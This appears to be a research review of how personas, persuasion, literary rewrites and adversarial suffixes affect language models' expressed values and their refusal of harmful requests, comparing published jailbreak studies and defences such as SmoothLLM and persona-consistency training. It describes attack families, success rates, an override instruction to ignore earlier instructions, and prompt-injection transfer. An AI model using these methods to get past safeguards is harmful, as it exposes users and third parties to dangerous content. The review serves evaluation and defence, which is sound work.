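| Version | No persona | Teacher | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
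| 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Mean | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.55 |

Even with no persona, the score varies by 1.2 points between the four versions. The teacher's effect in those versions is 1.0, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.4, an average of 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.29, so there is no clear evidence that this persona changes the score. The soldier's effect is 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.8, an average of 0.95 with a standard error of about 0.06. Someone who used only version 1 would conclude that both personas raise the score by about a point.

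The soldier persona's effect is clear even though it is smaller than the 1.2-point background range. Changing the version moves the scores with and without the persona together, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of the background variation. A researcher therefore needs to ask the questions with and without the persona in every version and check that the difference persists.

Repeating an identical prompt does not test whether a model's answers depend on how the prompt is presented. The robustness scores that Costa and colleagues calculated from ten repetitions measure chance variation, and a model could give the same answer every time under one layout but a different answer under another. The large political shifts that Yuan and colleagues produced by naming moral values are more reliable, because most of them kept their direction across different framings of the task. Varying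 the prompt is most important for checking small effects, such as the gain of a few hundredths in similarity when a persona's nationality matched that of the people in the comparison.

### Adding examples and reasoning steps

Some prompts are meant to change a model's answers, for example by adding worked examples or asking the model to reason through several stages before it judges. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared such prompts on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged whether the conduct in short scenarios was acceptable and who was at fault in longer stories from Reddit, and the researchers compared these judgements with human labels. They also tested refusal with WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and harmless requests.

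To combine tests with different scales, they rescaled each result:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Scores are rescaled so that the lowest across all combinations of model and prompt becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If accuracy ranges from 0.72 to 0.96, for example, an accuracy of 0.90 becomes 0.75. The safety score is the average of two rescaled scores, one for resisting harmful requests and one for answering harmless ones. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the moral judgement and safety scores, which is low if either is low.

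| Prompt | Moral judgement | Safety | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with brief reasoning | 0.966 | 0.686 | 0.802 |
| Examples only | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.802 |
| Role with stated values | 0.932 | 0.636 | 0.756 |
| Plain instruction | 0.847 | 0.358 | 0.504 |
| Answer, criticise, revise | 0.143 | 0.500 | 0.222 |
| Five-step thought experiment | 0.129 | 0.647 | 0.215 |

The last two prompts did badly on moral judgement, but rescaling exaggerates how badly. With the thought-experiment prompt, accuracy on the short scenarios was still 90.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.4% for Gemini, compared with 94.6% and 92.6% under the plain instruction. This prompt makes the model write questions about the case, answer them, write three summaries, choose one and give a judgement. It used about 12,500 tokens per case, roughly ten times as many as the prompts with examples. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a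 model's output can drift away from the moral question as its own text accumulates.

The same long procedure helped GPT-4.1 refuse harmful requests. The model complied with 16% of them after the thought experiment and 30% with a role prompt, and refused only 3% or 4% of the harmless requests both times. Examples with brief reasoning worked best for Gemini, lowering its compliance with harmful requests from about 70% or more to 9%, but it also refused 19% of harmless requests. Claude complied least, at 5%, when the prompt told it to weigh explicit values, but it then refused about a third of the harmless requests. A prompt that improves refusal may therefore worsen moral judgement, or just make the model more cautious.

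Another test measured whether models can distinguish small edits that change the correct judgement from those that do not, using 100 edits of each kind. For most of the best prompts, accuracy was two to five percentage points lower on the edited scenarios. Measuring consistency alone would miss such errors, because a model that judged every scenario acceptable would never change its answer.

The benefit of including examples is probably overstated, since they came from the same datasets as the test questions and may have shown the models how those datasets apply their labels. It is hard to judge whether a difference of a few points is meaningful, because Thomas and colleagues ran each test once, report no error bars, and give the benchmark's total size as 176 items although one of its four parts contains 200 pairs. The judgements treated as correct come from mostly Western, English-speaking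 people.

### Questionnaires and everyday answers

A model's questionnaire answers could stay consistent under every change of wording and option order and still be a poor guide to its other behavior. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examined this in eight open models. The researchers gave the models two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with 40 and 21 items, and two personality questionnaires, then compared the results with how likely the models were to write particular responses to ordinary requests.

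The requests came from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real questions to chatbots, advice columns and Reddit, each with five possible responses. Its creators had asked 681 people to rate how close each response was to their own thinking. A response counts as expressing benevolence, for instance, if people who value benevolence tend to identify with it. Song and colleagues calculated the log-probability of each response under each model, then averaged the results for each value to see which values the model favoured.

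The two value questionnaires ranked the ten Schwartz values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. The response probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.3 with either questionnaire. For the personality traits, the response probabilities had a correlation of 0.26 with the longer questionnaire and 0.11 with the shorter one.

In the human data, people's questionnaire answers helped predict which everyday responses they would identify with, even for people whose data the researchers had not used to link responses to values. It was therefore reasonable to expect some correspondence between the two measures in the models too, even though they may not measure the same thing.

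Song and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to how obvious it is what questionnaire items measure. For example, an item about having a forgiving nature plainly concerns agreeableness. When the researchers asked models whether an item measured a given value or trait, the models' average F1 score was 0.69 to 0.83 for the questionnaires and 0.09 for the everyday responses. A model that recognises the subject of an item can give the answer its post-training favours, and answer all the items on that subject similarly.

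To test this explanation, the researchers rewrote the items of the two longer questionnaires to make their subjects less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when the others have run out of things to say. Before the rewrite, the trait that a personality item measured explained 49% of the variation in scores, compared with 24% afterward. For values, the share fell from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Obvious wording therefore seems to account for much of the apparent consistency of personality scores, though the evidence is weaker for values.

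The probabilities are also an imperfect measure of behavior. The models did not write the five responses, though at least one was usually plausible. When the researchers ranked the five among ten answers that the model had written itself, the most probable of the five had a median rank of fourth out of 15. The method does not measure what a model would do in a long conversation or when using tools.

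### Persona shifts outside the questionnaire

Song and colleagues then gave seven of the models personas defined by sex, age, politics or education. For each persona, they compared the changes in the scores for the ten values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is negative if the two sets of changes run in opposite directions.

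Cosine similarity does not measure how large a persona's changes in values are. Suppose older people score 0.3 higher than average on tradition and 0.2 lower on stimulation. A persona that raises tradition by 0.9 and lowers stimulation by 0.6 has a similarity of 1 to this pattern, although its changes are three times too large.

| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | Everyday responses |
|---|---|---|
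| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Below university education | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | −0.03 |

On the questionnaire, most personas changed the values in roughly the right pattern, but the changes were more than three times as large as the human differences, relative to how much the ten values varied. In the everyday responses, the changes were smaller and matched the human direction for 40 of 80 combinations of persona and value, the number expected from guessing. The questionnaire alone would therefore have overstated how well these models represent demographic groups.

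The signs in the last column suggest another explanation, that adding any persona may have changed the models' style of response more than the choice of persona did. Men's differences from the average are roughly the reverse of women's, and the same is true of the political right and left. If a male and a female persona changed the probabilities in the same way, one would therefore match the human pattern and the other would appear to contradict it, as happened here. Song and colleagues describe the directions as incoherent and did not test this explanation.

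### Decisions in realistic scenarios

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared questionnaire answers with decisions in *Knowing But Not Doing*, a different study from the similarly named one on role-play jailbreaks. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 write actions that expressed each of the ten Schwartz values. In one request, a separated father planned to take his son to his new partner's house without consulting the mother. One action was for her to insist on being consulted in future, and another was to suggest a meeting about their agreement. Ten models and 47 people chose among such actions, four at a time, and completed the 40-item questionnaire.

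The models' average questionnaire profile correlated with their average pattern of decisions at only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for the people, so people also show a gap between stated values and choices. On average, the ten models made almost identical decisions, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, and the models' average correlated with the human average at 0.99. Some of this agreement may come from the options, because if the action written for one value is usually the most practical advice, most respondents will choose it whatever they value.

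Huang and colleagues also had five language models rewrite each prompt and measured how much the results varied. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), averaged over the values, was 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the scenario decisions. This suggests that decisions are the steadier measure.

The questionnaire and decision scores are hard to compare directly because they are calculated differently. A questionnaire score is an average rating from 1 to 6 over a few items, whereas a decision score is the share of thousands of choices that went to one value. If a new prompt changed 10% of the decisions but each value gained as many choices as it lost, the decision scores would stay the same. The rewritten questionnaire prompts also differed in more than style. One asked about the model's reasoning patterns, another asked it to respond like an individual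 reflecting on its internal state, and a third named the questionnaire and its author. These different tasks may account for part of the 9.3%.

In a second experiment, four models were asked either to pick the action that best matched a stated value or to answer as a person who held that value strongly. When asked directly for the matching action, they chose it 88.7% of the time. The persona lowered this figure slightly, and Gemini had the largest average drop, at 3.9%. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance", but the lower score need not be a failure, because a person who cares about achievement might sensibly choose another action when a child is ill.

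Even with that drop, the personas produced the matching action more than 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. By contrast, the demographic personas in Song and colleagues' study produced no recognisable human pattern in everyday responses. The two studies differ in their models and measures, but they suggest that a persona can strongly affect decisions when the prompt names the value and the options make it easy to recognise. The effect may be much weaker when the model has to infer the value from someone's age or sex and the situation offers no obvious cue.

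### Strings of characters and value questions

The search that produces adversarial suffixes could in principle target a particular answer to a political questionnaire instead of a reply that begins by agreeing to the request. No published study seems to have tried this, so the effect of such strings on a model's expressed values remains unmeasured.

The closest studies concern other kinds of judgement. *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades* (2024) describes an optimised suffix that raised the marks language models gave to many essays, though it sometimes lowered the marks of weak ones. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) studied reward models, which score answers during post-training. It searched for the answers they scored very high or very low in response to questions about the best or worst of something. The search varied only the answers, not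 the questions, so it does not show that a string in a prompt can change a model's opinions.

Some evidence suggests that changes to characters can alter a model's survey answers even when nobody has optimised them to do so. Oh and Demberg cite research in which typos and random letter changes significantly altered models' answers, although people are known to be robust to such changes. Kamal and colleagues found that the consistency of survey answers was 0.917 after spelling mistakes and 0.771 after label changes, which included both rare symbols and ordinary numerals.

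Readable additions can have larger effects. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and choose the answer of the group the model agreed with less. In models whose first stage of training had left no clear political leaning, this reversed 33% to 38% of the answers that had matched the group they agreed with more. It reversed 6% to 17% in models that had acquired a clear leaning at that stage and kept it. Merely attributing the opposing answer to a source reversed fewer answers in both sets of models. But a model that chooses an answer because the prompt tells it to is following an instruction, and its answers to other questions may not change.

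An adversarial string could produce a misleading result by making the model more likely to answer "A" whatever the question. A convincing study would have to show that the expressed opinion stayed the same when researchers reversed the options or let the model answer in its own words, and that random strings of the same length had less effect.

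## How well do current models resist roles and strings?

In 2026, several groups tested whether recent models still refuse harmful requests when a prompt adds a role, an argument or an adversarial string. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence published one of the most detailed tests, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026). It covers three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1) and 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from insults and fraud to malware and child abuse.

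### Templates, persuasion and search

Franco used four families of attack. The static family put each request into six fixed templates, including encodings, an imitation of an encyclopedia article and a well-known type of role-play. In one-shot persuasion, an attacker model (an open model without safeguards) rewrote the request once, using strategies such as an appeal to authority, a role or a hypothetical case. In the two adaptive families, the attacker model could respond to the target's replies. Iterative refinement revised a prompt after each refusal, while tree search developed several prompts at once and dropped the weaker ones.

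| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement (partial) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The contrast between templates and tree search is exaggerated because their attempts are counted differently. Each request adds six attempts to the first row, one per template, whereas a whole tree search counts as one attempt however many prompts it contains. The templates produced 80 confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8 in 46,956 attempts. If all 80 answers were to different requests, the templates succeeded on 1.0% of requests, still far below the 8.52% for tree search.

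About half of the successful tree searches against the two Fable models succeeded at the first step, when the attacker model had received little or no feedback. Making several attempts may therefore matter about as much as adapting to refusals.

Franco gives no separate rate for role-play. The counts show that, even if the role-play template caused every success in the static family, it worked on at most 1.0% of the requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. The roles used in persuasion have no comparable limit, so they could account for much or little of the 7.63% for Fable 5.1. None of the four families included adversarial suffixes found with gradients.

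### Judges, empty replies and a new attacker

An automatic scorer flagged possible successes during the attacks. Five models from five companies then judged the flagged answers, and Franco counted an answer as harmful if at least four of them labeled it harmful. Four judges labeled between 58% and 67% of these answers harmful, but Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled only 20% harmful. The next table combines persuasion and tree search, the two attack families used against all three target models, and shows how the rates depend on how many judges must agree.

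| Model | One judge | Three judges | Four judges | All five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 was the most resistant under every rule. The order of the other two depended on the rule, because Opus 4.8 had the highest rate when one or two votes were enough. An earlier version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority of three judges and reported maximum rates of 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5. One of those judges had approved nearly every flagged answer. With the new panel, the maximum rates fell to 8.52% and 5.02%.

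People have not checked a large sample of the answers. In a small sample that Franco read, about a fifth began like a refusal or an educational text and then supplied the requested content. One declined to help with emotional abuse but listed manipulative tactics as things to recognise. Franco counts such answers as harmful, which is reasonable for a test of whether the model withheld the content. But similar lists appear in advice for victims, so the answer may give an abuser little new help. The panel never saw answers that the first scorer missed, so the true rates could be higher.

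Empty replies also make the results harder to interpret. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply to 91.0% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. When Franco excluded the empty replies, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 disappeared. The persuasion rates, in the same order, were 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%, so the large differences remained.

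Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in their resistance to persuasion, but each model answered a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 returned nothing for the attacks that were easiest to recognise, the attacks it did answer were harder to recognise on average, and excluding the empty replies would make it look weaker than it is. The study also doesn't establish whether the model or a separate filter caused the empty replies, though either way the user gets no harmful answer.

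Another problem with comparing Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 months later, with a newer attacker model. A more capable attacker could raise the success rate even if the two targets were equally robust. Franco argues that a better attacker would raise the rates for all attacks about equally, whereas the increase was much larger for persuasion than for tree search. That assumption is doubtful, because skilful writing may matter more in persuasion, where the attacker has a single prompt, than in tree search, where it can discard failed attempts.

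Franco's other argument is stronger. Under tree search, the success rate for child-safety requests fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1, which a better attacker cannot explain. Franco has not retested Fable 5 with the new attacker, which would show how much of the difference in persuasion comes from the target.

### Familiar and unfamiliar wording

Fixed templates have very low success rates against current models, but harmful requests rewritten in unusual styles succeeded far more often in one study. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026) tested 31 models on harmful requests from AILuminate, an industry safety benchmark, both in their original wording and rewritten in literary and scholarly styles. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time. The paper gives an overall rate of 55.75% for its benchmark, with rates for the five styles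 ranging from about 37% to 65%.

(The paper also gives 55.14% for the rewritten requests alone. The overall rate should be lower than this if it includes the original requests, so the two figures must come from different counts. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.)

Much of the contrast with the Italian results comes from the choice of models. Rewritten requests succeeded least often against Anthropic's models, at an average of 16.73%. The averages were around 42% for OpenAI and Qwen and above 65% for several other developers. An average over many developers can therefore be high even if one developer's models are much more resistant. The study appeared before the release of Fable 5, so it could not include either of the two Fable models in the Italian study.

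But 16.73% is about 100 times the 0.17% for fixed templates on Opus 4.8. Differences in judging probably explain only a small part of this gap. Galisai and colleagues used a majority vote of three open models. In the Italian data, loosening the rule from four of five judges to three of five raised the rate for Opus 4.8 from 5.76% to 8.68%, an increase of only about half. The definition of harm may matter more. The judges in the rewriting study were told to mark an answer unsafe if it enabled harm or if it engaged positively with an unsafe request by offering advice or workarounds.

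The low rate for original requests shows that these judges seldom mistook a plain refusal for a harmful answer. It is weaker evidence that they judged the other answers correctly, because a long interpretation of an obscure text is harder to assess than a refusal. People reviewed only the cases that the judges flagged as uncertain or could not settle by majority vote.

The requests also differed. AILuminate includes requests for specialised advice on elections, finance, health and law, and those about elections succeeded more often than any other category, at 68.99%. Some of this advice may be much less dangerous than instructions for a violent crime. But rewritten requests about violent crimes still succeeded 60.25% of the time, so the milder categories don't explain the result.

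Another explanation is that the templates in the Italian study were familiar. Developers have known about such encodings and role-play prompts for years and can train models on them, while the literary styles were less likely to appear in safety training. Wei and colleagues' hypothesis of mismatched generalisation predicts this pattern. Franco concludes from the template results that obfuscation alone no longer works against frontier models, but the results from Galisai and colleagues suggest only that its best-known forms no longer work on some of the most resistant models. Neither study tested the other's prompts on its own models, which would be the most direct comparison.

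### Personas in Mistral models

Neither study isolates the effect of a persona. A small, informal experiment published online in 2026 did, using models from the French developer Mistral. The experimenter sent the models 30 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public collection, with and without a short instruction to answer as a fictional or historical character. The instruction was the same for every character, and the experimenter did not optimise it. An automatic grader scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1.

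Without a persona, two of Mistral's newest models, Mistral Small from March 2026 and Mistral Medium 3.5 from May, refused 93% to 97% of the requests, and their average harm scores were 0.03 to 0.04. With a persona, every Mistral model in the experiment scored between 0.45 and 0.51. Five open models from other developers, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 26B, averaged about 0.04 with the same personas, and none scored above 0.17 with any group of characters.

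Playing a villain raised the Mistral models' scores most and playing a hero least, but even playing a kindly wizard made them more likely to give harmful answers. Taking on a character generally seems to weaken refusal in these models, and a malicious character weakens it further. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments on other small models, a respectable persona had little effect on its own.

The experiment was too small to give precise rates. The experimenter checked only a sample of the high scores and tested no frontier models from other developers. But a rise from about 0.04 to nearly 0.5 is too large to come from a few unusual requests, and it appeared in both small and large models. The experiment also shows that a model can get better at refusing plain requests without becoming more resistant to personas.

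### Suffixes on newer and larger models

Tests of adversarial suffixes have mostly used smaller or older models than tests of persuasion. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the search method of Zou and colleagues to three open models of very different sizes. They used GPT-4o to judge the models' answers to two sets of harmful requests, one from AdvBench and one asking for computer code.

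| Model | Parameters | AdvBench | Harmful code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 4.0% | 12.3% |

The suffixes worked much less often on GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model. Tan and colleagues attribute this to size, arguing that a larger model makes the search for suffixes harder. But the three models come from three developers, and GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it answers, so the difference could equally come from training. Tan and colleagues also kept the searches short to save computing time, which may have made the largest model look more resistant than it is.

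Tan and colleagues' results for code suggest that resistance to a suffix depends on the subject of the request. They propose that harmful intent is harder for a model to detect in a programming task because similar code can have innocent uses.

The study also shows that an older scoring method inflated success rates. Many papers had counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked a phrase such as "I'm sorry". By that rule, suffixes succeeded on 93.3% of the AdvBench requests for the Qwen model, compared with 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful.

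*Sockpuppetting* (2026) found that requests with suffixes did little better than the requests alone on Gemma and Llama 3.1. It gives three possible reasons: its version of the search could stop early, the search depends partly on chance, and developers have probably trained newer models against such well-known attacks. Chance and implementation clearly matter, because papers report success rates from 23.7% to 88% for the same older model, Llama 2 7B. Scherbakov and colleagues' suffixes later worked far better on Llama 3.1 8B, so a weak result from one search is poor evidence that a model resists suffixes.

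For closed models, it matters whether a string found on an open model also works on them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) took suffixes found on Qwen3 4B and tried them on seven other models. These suffixes had a different purpose, which was to make prompt injections succeed. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page, and the attack succeeds if the agent follows it.

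Within the Qwen family, the suffixes still worked roughly a quarter to a third of the time, and more than a fifth of the time even on a model with 235 billion parameters. On GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they worked less than 2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, with success rates of 7.7% for suffixes made to work on many tasks and 1.9% for those made for a single task.

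These transfer rates are far lower than those of the best string of 2023, which succeeded at least a third of the time on several closed models. The comparison is loose, because following a hidden instruction is different from answering a harmful request, and the newer test used only 20 pairs of tasks. Still, it suggests that a suffix now works best on close relatives of the model used to find it. Size alone gives little protection within a family. All four closed models date from 2025, so the results don't show how well the 2026 flagships resist suffixes.

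### Differences between subjects

An attack's average success rate against a model can hide large differences between kinds of harm. The table shows how often tree search succeeded on some of the subjects in the Italian study.

| Subject | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Crime and economic harm | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
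| Information and politics | 5.4% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| Privacy | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The models differ even more on narrower subjects, with persuasion and tree search combined. Fable 5.1's highest rate was 45.6%, for psychological manipulation, and Opus 4.8's was 26.7%, for phishing and ransomware. Fable 5 was the most resistant model overall but had the worst result of the three for misinformation, at 21.7%. Franco therefore advises operators to test each new version on the subjects that matter to them, since an older version's results may not carry over.

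The UK AI Security Institute uses another measure, the time its researchers need to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a method that reliably extracts harmful and accurate information over many exchanges. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies described one model that took about five hours to break for requests about biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

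Davies attributes the differences in robustness between models mainly to the work that developers put into protecting particular subjects. In a public competition, more capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, but the effect was small. By contrast, one model took about ten minutes to break, while another released six months later took more than seven hours. Davies's team had still broken every model it had tried. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it depends on the team's skill and on which attacks are already public. Davies's talk is undated but mentions work on GPT-5, so the figures are probably about a year old and do not describe the newest models.

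This pattern helps explain why public claims about jailbreaks seem to conflict. A developer can correctly report that a model strongly resists requests about biological weapons, even though users quickly get the same model to write abusive text.

### Developers' own results

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 covers plain harmful requests in seven languages. Through the programming interface, without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them, a lower rate than Fable 5 (96.94%) or Opus 5 (96.34%). On Anthropic's consumer site, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 99.53%, so harmful responses were about 11 times less common there (0.47% compared with 5.33%).

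Anthropic says it graded strictly. In one response it counted as harmful, the model declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer. The evaluations also left out the real-time monitoring Anthropic uses in its products, so the rates measure the model more than the complete service.

The system card gives no success rate for role-play, but it reports that Fable 5.1 seemed somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that made a harmful request appear legitimate. For example, the model was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noted a similar weakness to fiction and role-play in Opus 5. These observations support the direction of the Italian result for persuasion and don't depend on Franco's change of attacker. But Anthropic describes the difference as small,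 whereas Franco's rates differ by a factor of 18.

The models handled single requests better than longer conversations. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests about child safety, but in only 84% of the longer test conversations on the subject did it behave appropriately throughout. On the consumer site, it did so in 100% of conversations.

Outside testers concentrated on cybersecurity, where Fable 5.1 had its additional safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing the model and found no universal jailbreak. Its testers obtained a working exploit in four sessions, but only with help from a second, less capable model. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or ambiguous queries and got useful information for two, both ambiguous. The Italian study also found low rates for cybersecurity on this model,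 so the high rates it found for persuasion do not contradict these results.

OpenAI has published less detail. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models took the same tests, the share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI's safety overview also describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks over long tasks. The refusal rates cannot be compared with Anthropic's figures, because the requests differ and an answer that is not a refusal may still be harmless.

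Anthropic has directly compared models from different developers, but only on prompt injection. According to the Opus 5 system card, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from a public competition, and Anthropic chose those that had worked across many models. The results need independent confirmation because Anthropic was comparing its own model with its rivals'. The system card also warns that tests with a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, since a model may resist them and still fail against new ones.

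Developers and outside testers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic rates a jailbreak's severity by how much capability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. It has found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. Franco instead counts individual harmful answers, and the same model produced 1,282 of them. A model can give many harmful answers to separate requests even if no single method gives access to its most dangerous abilities.

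## What makes a model keep its alignment under a role or a string?

A developer can defend a model by altering the prompt before the model receives it, training the model differently, or checking the answer before the user sees it. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) listed four requirements for a defence. It should stop attacks (including ones designed to get around it), keep ordinary answers useful, run efficiently and work with any model. The first two conflict, because a model that never answered would stop every attack but give no useful answers.

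### Random changes to the prompt

Robey and colleagues noticed that adversarial suffixes are fragile. On Vicuna and Llama 2, changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack success rate below 1%.

SmoothLLM uses this fragility to defend the model. It makes several copies of the prompt and changes some randomly chosen characters in each, without needing to know whether the prompt contains a suffix. The model answers every copy, a judge labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the user receives one of the answers from the majority group.

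Suppose a prompt has 100 characters, the last 40 of which are an adversarial suffix, and SmoothLLM replaces ten characters in each copy. Suppose also that the suffix stops working once three of its characters have changed. At least three of the ten replacements will fall within the suffix about 85% of the time, so one altered copy stops the attack with a probability of 0.85. The probability that at least three of five copies do so is

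10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.97

With 11 copies it is more than 99%.

A role in ordinary English is much harder to disrupt by changing characters. "You arw a shep's cook im 1850" has three wrong characters and still clearly describes a ship's cook. If a 40-character role kept working until 20 of its characters had changed, replacing ten would not disable it. Taking a majority vote across altered copies can even weaken the defense. If each copy stops an attack only 30% of the time, a majority of five copies stops it about 16% of the time.

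Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM reduced the success of two other string-search methods to near zero and also worked against PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes readable prompts. They also found that SmoothLLM resisted a string search adapted to the defence. It requires one run of the model for each copy of the prompt and slightly reduces performance on ordinary tasks.

A later test by another group was less favourable. In *Disentangling Intent from Role*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) attacked two models with personas produced by an automated search. SmoothLLM lowered the attacks' average success rate from 60.1% to 33.6% on Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 30.2% to 24.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. SmoothLLM changes characters throughout the prompt, so some of that reduction may have come from damaging the harmful requests.

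*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random changes with rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning. It reports that this balances robustness and ordinary performance better than competing defences, on three models and three attacks. An accurate rewrite should break up an unreadable string, but it may well preserve a role, because the role is part of the prompt's meaning.

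Other input defences look for improbable text, often by measuring its perplexity. A perplexity of 44 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice between 44 equally likely options. Ordinary story openings had roughly that perplexity in an experiment in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2025). The strings that successfully replaced those openings in an ordinarily trained model had a perplexity of about 17,000, so a filter could easily have caught them. However, newer search methods look for fluent strings to avoid such filters, and persona prompts are already fluent.

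### Making refusal independent of the role

Because a role is hard to remove from the prompt, Li and colleagues instead trained models to ignore it when deciding whether to refuse. Their target, for every harmful request q and persona p, is

P(safe answer | p, q) ≈ P(safe answer | q)

The persona may still affect the style of the answer. Li and colleagues call this the structural separation hypothesis. It describes how an ideal model would behave and is not a finding about existing models.

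The method is a form of self-play, with an attacking side and a defending side. On the attacking side, a language model rewrites and combines persona descriptions, and a program keeps those that most often lead to harmful answers. The defending side then trains the model on the results, using a loss with three parts:

loss = preference loss + 0.1 × ordinary loss + consistency loss

The preference loss favours safe answers over the harmful ones that the personas produced. The ordinary loss comes from examples of normal, helpful answers. The consistency loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers without the persona and its answers with it.

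To simplify, suppose the model can only refuse or comply. Without a persona it refuses 98% of the time, and with one it refuses 20% of the time. The consistency loss is then

0.98 × log(0.98 / 0.20) + 0.02 × log(0.02 / 0.80) ≈ 1.48

If training raises refusal under the persona to 95%, the loss falls to about 0.01. The method treats the answers without a persona as fixed, because training could otherwise reduce the loss by weakening those refusals until they matched the ones under the persona.

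The training set had 20,000 pairs of safe and harmful answers, half of them involving personas, and 15,000 ordinary examples. A third of the ordinary examples had answers written in character, to keep the model from learning to associate every persona with harm. Training took about three hours on four consumer graphics cards.

Li and colleagues tested the models on seven sets of harmful requests, using new personas they had developed separately from descriptions of personality types. The table shows average attack success rates.

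| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 30.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 33.6% | 24.0% |
| Model checks its own answer | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Full method without the consistency loss | 9.9% | 7.2% |
| Full method | 5.4% | 5.2% |

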